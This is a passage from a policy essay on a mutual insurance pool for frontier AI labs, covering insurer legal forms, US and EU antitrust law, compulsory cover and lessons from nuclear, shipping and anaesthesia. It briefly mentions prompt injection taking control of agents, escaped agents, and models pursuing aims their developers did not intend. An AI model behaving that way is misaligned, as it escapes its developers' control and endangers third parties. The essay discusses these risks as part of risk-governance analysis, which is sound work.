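**Published ratings.** INPO keeps its grades private, on the theory that public ones would make plants defensive. Weil points to a contrasting example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund and which publishes its ratings. It can usually buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the manufacturer's help. An AI pool could similarly publish the results of tests on models that anybody can buy, since those tests don't depend on lab employees being candid. Grades based on internal inspections are harder to publish. If a low grade could cost a lab billions in sales, the lab would dispute every sentence of the report, and inspectors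 might soften their findings to avoid the argument. For these inspections, the pool could publish only whether a lab's cover is full, restricted or suspended, which customers and lenders need to know anyway.

A developer that the pool rejects should be able to appeal, with written reasons, a hearing within a fixed time and a decision from people with no stake in its competitors. American law gives hospitals an incentive to offer similar safeguards when they discipline doctors. A 1986 act largely protects doctors from damages for disciplining a colleague if they reasonably believed it would improve care and gave the colleague fair notice and a hearing. Congress could offer the pool similar protection in return for fair appeals.

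If insurance is compulsory, an applicant also needs temporary cover during the appeal, or the delay alone could ruin it. Suppose the appeal takes six months and the applicant has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $120 billion accident. The pool's expected loss over that time is $600 million. If the applicant has $50 billion and must pay all of it first, the pool's expected loss falls to $350 million, which it could charge as a provisional premium. A start-up couldn't afford that, so the regulator would have to arrange smaller cover for it and limit what it could train or release until the panel decided.

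## Forming the pool lawfully and getting developers to join

The founders of a pool must choose a legal form of insurer and comply with competition law, under which agreements among nearly all the companies in an industry are suspect. They must also recruit developers that would, on average, pay more inside the pool than outside it. The law allows a careful pool a fair amount of freedom, but recruitment is harder and probably requires a dedicated law.

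### Four legal forms

In the mid-1980s many American businesses couldn't find liability insurance at any price. Congress responded with the Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986, which lets businesses with similar liabilities jointly own an insurer called a risk retention group. One state licenses the group and supervises its finances, and the group can cover members in any other state after registering there. Those other states can do little beyond taxing its premiums, policing how it handles claims and asking a court to stop it if its finances become dangerously weak.

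A risk retention group may cover only what its members owe to other people, so it couldn't pay a lab for income lost while a dangerous model was off the market. Only insured members can own it. It may not turn a company away solely to give its members a competitive advantage, but this rule is weak because a pool can nearly always give a safety reason as well, as the insurer did in the nurse-midwives case. State guaranty funds, which pay claims when an insurer fails, don't cover these groups. A state that requires insurance for a licence can refuse to accept a group's policy, so any law requiring AI insurance should explicitly accept these policies.

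Bermuda is the usual home for an offshore mutual. Its supervisor, the Bermuda Monetary Authority, gives insurers more freedom over what they cover and how they raise money. American regulators would have no automatic right to see the pool's books. Members would normally owe a 4 percent federal tax on premiums paid abroad, or about $18 million a year on the $440 million premium in the earlier example. Large American companies founded two offshore insurers, ACE and XL, in 1985 and 1986 because they couldn't buy enough liability cover at home. Both later sold shares to the public and became ordinary commercial insurers, and a developers' pool could do the same.

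A group captive is an insurer owned by several companies and licensed under the captive law of a state or foreign country. It can cover property as well as liability, but it has no general right to operate across state lines. Many group captives therefore pay a fully licensed insurer to issue the policies and pass the risk back to them. That insurer still owes the claims if the captive can't pay, and nobody would accept that obligation for a $120 billion accident. Tax is another difficulty. In 2002 the Internal Revenue Service accepted a group captive in a highly concentrated industry as real insurance, but no member had more than 15 percent of the ownership, votes or risk. A pool of equal members would need at least seven to meet that description, and there may not be seven frontier developers.

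Trout wants a joint underwriting association, a pool of commercial insurers, as a fallback. States create these associations through legislation or through their insurance commissioners. No federal agency supervises insurers in general, so a national association would need an act of Congress or cooperation among several states. California could create one for the insurers it licenses, and that association would reach most of the large American labs.

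| Form | Owners | What it may cover | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk retention group | Its insured members only | Members' liability to others, in every state | The licensing state, with limited powers for the others |
| Offshore mutual | Its members | Almost anything | The foreign regulator |
| Group captive | Several companies | Liability and property, within its licence | The licensing state or country |
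| Joint underwriting association | Commercial insurers share its losses | The risk named by the law or order that creates it | The state insurance commissioner |

Whichever form the pool takes, a supervisor will ask how it would pay claims. European supervisors let some shipowners' clubs count as capital part of their right to call on members for more money. A supervisor would be less willing to count a promise of $30 billion from a lab whose wealth is mostly the value of its own shares. Deposits could cover the first few billion dollars, since four labs that deposited $1 billion each could pay for two losses of $2 billion each. Above that, the supervisor would have to accept calls that members pay over several years.

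A risk retention group seems the best fit for an American pool, because it gives one US regulator access to the books and requires its members to own it. Foreign developers could join if they had similar liabilities.

### What the shipowners' clubs had to change

Insurance pools restrict competition almost by definition, and the twelve clubs of the International Group have had to justify theirs to the European Commission for forty years. The most sensitive rules concern owners who switch clubs. Suppose an owner with a bad record pays $1 million a year, and another club offers to insure his ships for $600,000. Because the clubs share their larger claims, all twelve would pay for the discount. They therefore agreed to limit how far a club could undercut the old rate in an owner's first year, which looks like price-fixing to a competition lawyer.

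In 1985, after the clubs had loosened the rules on quotations, the Commission exempted the arrangement for ten years. It objected again in the 1990s, partly because the clubs had agreed that each must offer cover of about $18 billion, far more than many owners wanted. The clubs cut this minimum to about $4.25 billion. They also agreed to compete freely on the part of the premium that pays for their own running costs, and to publish a measure of those costs. In 1999 the Commission exempted the revised agreements for another ten years. It accepted that the clubs needed to share claims because no single club could offer such high cover.

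The Commission opened a third inquiry in 2010 to see whether the clubs' joint reinsurance and claims-sharing kept other insurers out. It closed the case in 2012 because the evidence wasn't strong enough, without requiring the clubs to change anything.

An AI pool could make the same argument about necessity, since Trout expects no commercial insurer to sell much more than $500 million of cover, but it should expect the same objections. Labs should be free to buy more cover elsewhere or leave for another insurer. If a lab leaves, the pool's managers could tell the new insurer about unfinished safety work, which would deal with most of the problem that the clubs' price rule was meant to solve. However, the pool could not get an advance exemption like the clubs' because the European Union abolished that system in 2004. A later EU rule gave pools for entirely new risks three years of automatic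 protection, but it expired in 2017.

### The American exemption for insurance

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts "the business of insurance" from federal antitrust law where states regulate it. An offshore mutual would have a weaker claim to the exemption, since no state supervises it.

The Supreme Court reads the antitrust exemption for insurance narrowly. In *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors whether other chiropractors' fees were reasonable. The Court held that the exemption didn't protect this peer review, partly because the review didn't spread risk and involved people outside the insurance industry. An AI pool's formula for sharing losses would probably qualify as insurance. A committee of rival engineers judging a lab's work might not, which is another reason to use the pool's own inspectors. An agreement among labs about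 when to release their models almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

The exemption also doesn't cover boycotts. *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993) concerned insurers and reinsurers accused of forcing others to drop some kinds of liability cover. The Court said that withholding unrelated business to make somebody accept certain terms is a boycott, but refusing to sell except on those terms is not. A pool can therefore refuse to cover a lab that won't let inspectors in. If its members also refused to sell that lab computing power until it joined, they would risk losing the exemption.

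Where the exemption doesn't apply, courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever their benefits. They judge most joint safety standards under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety alone does not justify restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

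Companies can misuse a vote on a standard to keep out a rival product. In 1980 a private association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, for its model safety code. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The producers had raised fire-safety concerns about plastic, but a jury found that they had broken antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). An AI pool would invite the same suspicion if, for example, closed-model developers voted to refuse cover for any lab that publishes its model weights.

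The pool can reduce its antitrust risk by using premiums rather than bans. A rule that no member may release a new model before June is an agreement to limit output, whereas a higher premium for models that haven't passed certain tests leaves each lab free to pay and go ahead. This difference shrinks if the law makes insurance compulsory, because refusing cover then keeps a model off the market. A government regulator would need to approve such refusals. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which was controlled by practising dentists and had driven cheaper teeth-whiteners out of business, because no state official had actively supervised it.

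### What US authorities had said by December 2026

Labs planning a pool in late 2026 had no current federal guidelines. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace it (DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026)). The FTC listed information sharing and "conditional dealing with competitors" among the possible subjects, and a pool would involve both. The agencies extended the comment deadline to 21 May (Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026)). New guidance was still pending when a law firm published *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, which also shows that states can bring their own cases.

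Officials became more sceptical in the autumn, when the heads of several labs called for slower development. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). By October the administration was calling the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

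These remarks were mostly about an agreed slowdown, which is much harder to defend than shared insurance. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company didn't need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks the labs have more room to cooperate than the waiver debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

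Labs' own lawyers are more cautious. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often name their lawyers' antitrust worries as a main reason for not collaborating more. Within a week of Lehane's remark, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). American courts triple the damages in such cases. If 50 million subscribers each overpaid by $2 a month for three months, the damages would be $300 million and the award $900 million. By the earlier figures, the pool's precautions and inspections save a net $160 million a year, so losing one such case could cost the labs more than five years of savings.

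Congress was considering a narrower exemption in a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, which would let developers share information about certain security risks. Google has publicly supported the bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026)). According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action and prove that they qualified for protection, and price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. The website PolicyRisk describes the bill as also covering agreements to delay or limit AI, which the senators' summary doesn't mention. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, so a pool's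 founders should check what the final version contains.

The bill would help a pool circulate warnings about stolen models or escaped agents, but it wouldn't obviously protect the pool's premiums, penalties or membership decisions. The founders should ask the Justice Department for a business review letter covering those, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One of the Chamber's experts urged the department to reply promptly. It can do so, since in 2020 it promised answers within seven days for joint projects on the covid pandemic.

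### Why labs might stay out

For a lab with $50 billion, joining the pool costs more than staying out, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose outside the pool. A lab rich enough to pay for its own accidents may instead stay out because it thinks it is safer than the rest.

Suppose four such labs have yearly chances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 percent of causing a $120 billion accident. If they share losses equally, each expects to pay $600 million a year. The safest would expect to pay only $240 million on its own, so it leaves. The other three then expect to pay $720 million each, but the safest of them would expect to pay $480 million alone, so it leaves too. The last two expect to pay $840 million each, and the safer one would also save money by leaving. Labs that badly want protection against a huge loss might stay anyway, and charging each lab according to its risk would stop the departures.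 But several labs may each sincerely believe they are the safest, and a lab that believes this will think almost any shared price too high.

Google and Microsoft could also avoid joining the pool because they already own captive insurers. If the law merely required $2 billion of cover, either could put the money into its captive and be insured on paper. Trout warns that this would leave the rest of the industry "out in the cold", which would weaken competition and slow innovation. A captive also doesn't sell to anyone else, so a bad credit rating needn't stop it from taking more risk if its parent wants it to.

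### Trout's mandate

Trout therefore proposes making insurance compulsory, on these terms:

- Only the few developers at the frontier have to buy it. If smaller ones are included, the amount could depend on the scale of their operations.
- It covers the short list of catastrophes described earlier, without the usual exclusions, up to a limit of about $2 billion or more.
- The insurer can't be a pure captive, and it needs a high financial rating, such as an A from AM Best.
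- Government encourages the developers to form a mutual. If they don't, it makes commercial insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association.

The rating is meant to help the insurer resist pressure from its members to charge too little. Trout also suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, and that the law might make the developer the only party victims can sue, so that insurers could concentrate their capacity. A cap on liability would cut premiums too. Trout thinks a high cap would do little harm, because liability beyond a certain level probably wouldn't make labs much more careful. The earlier $2 trillion example suggests otherwise, since some precautions are worth buying only if somebody counts the whole loss.

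The ban on captives has a gap. A highly rated insurer could sell Google a $2 billion policy and then reinsure all of it with Google's own captive. The policy would satisfy the mandate, but Google would still bear the entire loss. The law should therefore limit how much risk beyond an agreed retention can return to the developer.

The threat of a joint underwriting association may also be weaker than it looks. Trout expects it to charge considerably more than a mutual. Suppose the association charges 6 to 10 percent for $2 billion of cover and doesn't require the $120 million precaution, while a mutual requires it and also inspects. The table compares a lab's average yearly costs in millions of dollars, including accident losses above $2 billion, which the lab would pay itself.

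| | Mutual | Joint underwriting association |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 86, of which 80 is for inspection | 120 to 200 |
| Precaution | 120 | 0 |
| Expected uninsured loss | 144 | 240 |
| Total | 350 | 360 to 440 |

The mutual saves the lab $10 million to $90 million a year, which is at most 0.13 percent of revenue for a company with Anthropic's $68 billion a year. A lab that disliked being inspected, or that feared a lawsuit over cooperating with rivals, might give up those savings to stay out. The association should therefore inspect as strictly as the mutual would, because otherwise labs could choose it to avoid stricter inspection.

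A new mutual might also have trouble getting an A rating when it has four members, no claims history and a risk that could hit all of them at once. If the law required the rating from the first day, it could block the insurer it was meant to create. Giving the mutual two or three years to get the rating, with members' deposits held in trust in the meantime, would avoid this.

### Can an insurer judge one lab's risk?

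In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the main critics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, argue from the history of cyber insurance. According to Trout, they think insurers would find it very difficult to assess a particular AI company's risk and would instead set prices by things they can easily check, such as the company's size and the industries it serves. Insurers might also fill the policies with exclusions.

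Trout's mandate bans the most important exclusions. Trout concedes that pricing is difficult but says a government agency would have the same problem, since nearly all the expertise is inside the labs. A mutual could draw on that expertise. Insurers can also make cover conditional on a specific practice. Cyber insurers, for example, require customers to log in with a second proof of identity. Trout's AI example is protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take control of an agent. Even a premium based only on size would discourage labs from expanding too fast.

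The reply about size is convincing, but that premium wouldn't reward a lab for taking more care. The reply about conditions depends on knowing which practices work. A second login check was a well-understood defense against stolen passwords long before insurers required it, but nobody has an equally reliable way to stop a capable model from pursuing aims its developer didn't intend.

Allen also supports the critics, noting that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that even then insurers had no good way to verify what their customers were doing. An AI insurer that relies on questionnaires could have the same problem. A mutual with a contractual right to enter its members' labs would start with better information than cyber insurers ever had, though it would still have to interpret what it found. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection is therefore stronger against ordinary insurers with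 many customers than against a pool that inspects four labs closely and sets conditions instead of relying on precise prices.

### Licensed verifiers instead of a pool

Private verifiers could inspect the labs without a pool. In the main proposals, government sets the safety goals and licenses organisations that check whether developers meet them. No developer has to pay for a rival's accident, and the labs don't have to agree on anything with each other, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. Legislators clearly find this easier to start with than a pool. Weil describes a Virginia study of the idea and a pilot scheme in Connecticut, where certification helps a company in court without fully shielding it. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits failed in 2026.

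Fathom, the non-profit that drafted model legislation for such schemes, previously described certification as voluntary for companies. It now wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms (Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). It also thinks competition between verifiers suits the voluntary part better, which is a sensible concession because labs could choose the most lenient of the competing verifiers.

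Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from a lab and expects to lose the contract if it fails the lab. Approving the lab adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident, which would destroy the verifier's $500 million business. Approval therefore costs the verifier an average of $1 million a year, while failing the lab costs it $20 million. If a regulator assigned verifiers to labs and the labs couldn't dismiss them, the verifier would no longer lose $20 million by failing the lab. But it would still have only $1 million a year at stake in preventing a $120 billion accident, while the other three labs in an equal pool would together have $180 million a year at stake.

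Verifiers also don't compensate anyone. But a pool could hire licensed verifiers as its inspectors, and labs might accept audits if insurers demanded them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, named insurers' demands as one possible route to independent audits when he launched an institute to promote them (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026)). The institute's funders include AIUC, Trout's employer, which would gain from such demands.

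If Congress won't require insurance, verifiers assigned by a regulator are probably the better first step. They could begin work while the labs are still arguing about how to divide losses, and a later pool could use their reports as evidence when setting its terms.

### Labs and tankers that stay outside

A mandate reaches only developers that a government can punish for ignoring it. Shipping has long relied on ports to enforce insurance, but some tankers now operate without cover from recognised clubs. Many of them carry oil from Russia, Iran or Venezuela to buyers who don't insist on club cover. Norwegian authorities and journalists found that one company, Ro Marine, had issued false insurance certificates to tankers. When the tanker *Pablo* exploded off Malaysia in 2023, killing three of its crew, it had no known insurer, and the wreck stayed there for months.

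Like a tanker that needs to enter an American port, a foreign AI developer that sells to American businesses depends on access that the American government can restrict. The government could bar cloud companies from hosting the developer's models, or businesses from buying access to them, unless the developer had recognised cover. The developer might then join the pool, buy equivalent cover or leave the American market. A lab with no American customers would not have this reason to get cover, even though its model could still damage an American power grid.

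Open-weight models are harder to control. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on private computers, and border inspections won't detect the copying. The developer may earn nothing from those copies and have little money to pay victims. A law could make large cloud providers insure the open models they host, which would cover much of the commercial use but not a criminal running a model on a few machines. It could also require developers to be insured before they publish weights, which would at least bind developers within the country. A careful pool would charge more for open weights only where its tests show that they add danger.

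Members might complain that insurance helps uninsured foreign rivals. In the four-lab example, membership costs each lab a total of about $560 million a year, less than 1 percent of revenue for a company as large as Anthropic, so few customers would leave over the price. A three-month delay to a new model would give outsiders a much larger advantage. The fiercest arguments are therefore likely to be about delays, especially when an uninsured lab is about to release a similar model.

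Oil-importing countries have also dealt with the other half of the problem, paying the victims. Companies that receive oil by sea contribute to international funds that compensate people for a spill, up to a limit, if the shipowner can't. An AI fund could collect a levy on purchases of AI services. However, Trout ranks funds with a flat levy, like the American one for oil spills, among the worst arrangements for moral hazard, and would accept one only alongside strict regulation. An AI fund would also grow slowly. If American businesses spent $200 billion a year on AI services, a 0.5 percent levy would raise $1 billion a year and take 120 years to pay for one $120 billion accident. Such a fund could pay for smaller disasters caused by outsiders, but a government would have to pay for most of a large one.

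### The politics of late 2026

The labs are getting outside inspection before they have any arrangement to share losses. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are set. A pool could use the auditors' reports, but a company can hire an auditor under the accord without taking on any of a rival's losses.

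The bills before Congress could do more to create demand for a pool. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Labs would then have more to insure, especially if victims didn't have to prove carelessness. But liability alone wouldn't require a lab to buy insurance or stop it from using a captive, and most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The Democrats' large gains in the November elections make new AI laws more likely, though President Trump has opposed broad restrictions (do Rosario, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026).

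OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers commit to common limits on their models' abilities until they can understand and monitor those models better. Sam Altman endorsed the idea. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt dangerous development and to place outside evaluators inside the labs (Eastland 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems*). He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train later ones.

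Labs that agree among themselves not to cross a limit invite the kind of lawsuit that four of them already face. But if the government sets the limit, a pool can make compliance a condition of cover without its members having agreed to restrict anything. A pool would also give labs a financial reason to report a rival that was secretly over the limit, which neither company's proposal, as reported, would do.

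No frontier developer seems to have publicly backed a mutual, although a comment to a trade publication or a congressional office could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest thing to support is that OpenAI and Anthropic employees co-wrote the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, but only Trout vouches for all of it.

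## Judging whether a pool reduces harm

Accidents have become much rarer in American nuclear power, shipping and anaesthesia, and insurers or peer inspectors played a part in all three. But regulation, technology and the cost of an accident also changed. Trout's 2025 article sets a sensible test of whether there is less harm than there would have been if liability, markets and self-interest had operated without insurance. Few studies come close to measuring this difference.

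### Fewer reactor shutdowns, and several possible causes

According to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, significant events at American reactors, such as failed safety equipment, fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from more than 500 a year to about 50. The NRC's *Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that significant events have been almost zero for more than 25 years. An unofficial tally, NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, shows an average of about 30 automatic shutdowns a year since 2011.

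Trout writes that this improvement in nuclear safety came "in no small part thanks to insurers". The NRC credits regulation in its fact sheet and doesn't mention INPO, the operators' inspection institute. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, NEI, the industry's trade body, attributes better safety to the industry's own improved performance. The NRC's figures start in 1985, six years after the Three Mile Island accident, so they can't show what changed when INPO began.

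In *Learning by Accident*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) followed 47 reactors through 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991 and estimated the risk that a running reactor would have to shut down unexpectedly. Such shutdowns usually start with a fault, and a sudden stop puts heavy strain on the equipment. Adjusted for recent refuelling and repairs, the average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49 percent lower in 1986–91.

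Ordinary learning doesn't explain this pattern well. Reactors normally improve quickly when they are new and then level off, but these improved faster in their second decade. The worst plants also improved most. Twelve of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. The best plants stayed about the same, whereas luck alone would have made them look worse later.

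This is what we would expect if somebody was pressing the laggards, but we can't tell from the study whether it was INPO or the NRC. Every American nuclear utility had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Meanwhile, the NRC was writing new rules and keeping some plants closed for years. Neither reactor at Peach Bottom, where INPO pressed hard in private, showed a significant improvement. The analysis doesn't cover insurers.

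The measure also has a serious weakness, which David and colleagues acknowledge. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the reactor with the lowest risk of an unplanned shutdown was the plant's other reactor, which had the same valve flaw that helped to wreck the damaged one. An AI developer could likewise have very few everyday incidents and still have a flaw that causes a catastrophe.

Avoiding shutdowns also saves a nuclear operator money. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). An AI lab gets no comparable saving when it prevents harm to strangers, so the same inspections might achieve less at a lab.

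Camacho also cites research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as evidence that INPO reduced shutdowns. This appears to be a 1998 thesis by Humera Khan, which used a computer simulation to model how INPO helps a utility learn. A simulation that includes such an effect can show how it might work but isn't independent evidence that it happened.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) provides separate evidence for regulation. It compares reactors by how long the government spent reviewing their operating licences. A 10 percent longer review was associated with nearly 4 percent fewer reportable safety events once the reactor was running. The result held after many statistical controls, but reactors with longer reviews may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

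Ownership also changed from the late 1990s, as price-regulated utilities sold about half of the reactors to companies that sell power in competitive markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales and found that safety improved at the sold ones. The new owners lost more revenue when a plant was closed, and Hausman thinks this led them to maintain their plants better. This explanation depends on a regulator strict enough to close unsafe plants, and the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare.

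*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a reanalysis that corrected problems in the data and methods, found a much smaller effect. That effect was no longer significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. In any case, the sales came too late to explain the improvement before 1991.

Peer inspection of nuclear plants probably helped, since the timing fits and the worst plants improved the most. But it worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, and nobody has measured how much the insurers added. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient" in a presentation.

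### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it was bulging and cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

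INPO had been evaluating American plants for two decades by then, and the NRC had inspectors permanently on site. The inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid, but they didn't recognise what these meant. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" during the years when the corrosion was probably growing. The good rating led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. An AI pool that inspects its best-rated members less often should therefore keep some random inspections for everyone.

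The danger was also well known. A French reactor had developed similar cracks in 1991. Two years later, American industry groups predicted that routine inspections would find any leak long before it did serious damage, and the NRC accepted this. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the event was preventable. It blamed the plant, the industry and the NRC itself for not following up on what had happened elsewhere, and passing on such lessons was one of INPO's main jobs.

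After inspectors found dangerous cracks at another American plant in 2001, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then compromised by letting it run until mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even this low estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepted. A pool that asks a lab to delay a profitable model should expect the same kind of bargaining.

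The plant stayed closed for two years. FirstEnergy later filed a claim with NEIL, the operators' mutual insurer, and consultants hired for the resulting dispute argued that the hole had opened within weeks. In 2007 the NRC demanded an explanation, because the company had earlier said that the corrosion took years. A pool needs its own investigators after a large loss, because the member has a financial interest in what the investigation finds.

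Davis-Besse is one near miss in a fleet of about a hundred reactors, and inspections may have prevented others that nobody heard about. But it shows that a peer inspectorate, two insurers and a regulator can all fail to stop a known problem.

### Safer ships, but whose doing?

The world lost more than 200 large ships a year in the 1990s and fewer than 30 in 2023, according to the insurer Allianz. The shipowners' clubs expanded their inspections during this period, but ports also became stricter about detaining unsafe ships, governments required double hulls on oil tankers, and satellite navigation spread. We can't tell from the overall trend how much each of these changes contributed.

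Some critics suspected the clubs of keeping bad ships in business. Nigel Carden, deputy chairman of the company that manages the UK P&I Club, asked whether the clubs raise standards or their cover subsidises owners who neglect their ships. *Marine insurers should refuse to pay says OECD* reports that in 2002 a committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) called on insurers to refuse cover for such ships until their owners had fixed them. The OECD's *Rapport sur la suppression de l'assurance de la navigation sous-normes* (2004) examined whether insurers could help get rid of substandard shipping.

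A club can refuse bad owners only if it can identify them. In *Tightening the screw on substandard shipping*, Coghlin explains that the bad owners who remain are hard to spot and wants insurers to share more information, even if that requires changes to competition law. The geographer Paul Bennett, who studied the clubs around 2000, called their arrangement mutuality "at a distance". Members of a worldwide club don't know each other as the founders did, so managers rely on surveys and rules. Bennett's work helps explain how the clubs influence owners, but it doesn't measure how many accidents they prevent.

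Comparing clubs by how often ports detain their ships wouldn't be enough to tell whether a club reduces harm. Suppose ports detain 2 percent of the ships in one club and 4 percent of those in another. The first club may be making its members safer, or it may just be turning away unsafe ships, which then join the second.

The clubs' own age limits offer a better comparison. Some clubs survey ships that are at least 10 years old when they join. Ships that join at nine and at eleven are otherwise much alike, so if surveys prevent accidents, the older group should have fewer claims than its age would suggest. In clubs that start surveying at 12 years, ships that join at eleven should show no such reduction. The clubs have the claims records to make these comparisons, and a pool that wants to copy their surveys should ask them to.

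### What made anaesthesia safer

The case for an insurer's influence is stronger in anaesthesia, because payouts led fairly directly to a change in practice. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985, when their own insurer was paying heavily for anaesthesia injuries. John Eichhorn, who helped write the standards, later counted serious accidents caused only by anaesthesia in relatively healthy patients. He found 10 among 757,000 patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards.

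The accident rate fell by about two-thirds, but with only 11 accidents in total, this is weak evidence that the standards helped. If they had made no difference, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of at most one accident in the later group.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project in the mid-1980s. The project collected files on finished malpractice cases from many insurers, so its reviewers could see patterns that a single hospital or insurer would miss. In 1989 they judged that better monitoring could have prevented almost a third of the injuries they examined. But they knew how each case had ended, and knowing the outcome tends to make an accident look easier to prevent than it was.

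Trout and colleagues say that the project's findings helped to reduce deaths sharply. The size of that reduction is disputed. In a 1999 report, the US Institute of Medicine put anaesthesia deaths at about two per 10,000 operations in the early 1980s and one per 200,000 or 300,000 by the late 1990s. Robert Lagasse argued in 2002 that the rate was still nearer one in 13,000 and that the widely cited figures came from studies that counted deaths in different ways.

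The new monitors' contribution is also uncertain. Frederick Cheney and colleagues reported in 2006 that the share of the project's claims involving death or brain damage had fallen since 1975, but the fall didn't seem to follow the spread of the monitors. A Danish trial in the early 1990s randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have their blood oxygen monitored or not. Doctors noticed many more cases of low oxygen in the monitored group, but there was no significant difference in serious complications or deaths, though the trial was too small to detect a change in deaths this rare.

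The Wall Street Journal reported in 2005 that anaesthetists were paying less for malpractice insurance, after inflation, than they had 20 years earlier. The drop is consistent with fewer or less serious injuries.

The insurers provided a financial reason to act and files showing what was going wrong. Anaesthetists wrote the standards, manufacturers made the monitors practical, and a 1982 television documentary had already alarmed the public. Harvard's insurer probably deserves a good deal of credit for the early change there, but insurers in general deserve much less for the national decline. An AI pool could study near misses in the same way, but it won't have thousands of finished court cases to learn from.

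### Does ownership matter?

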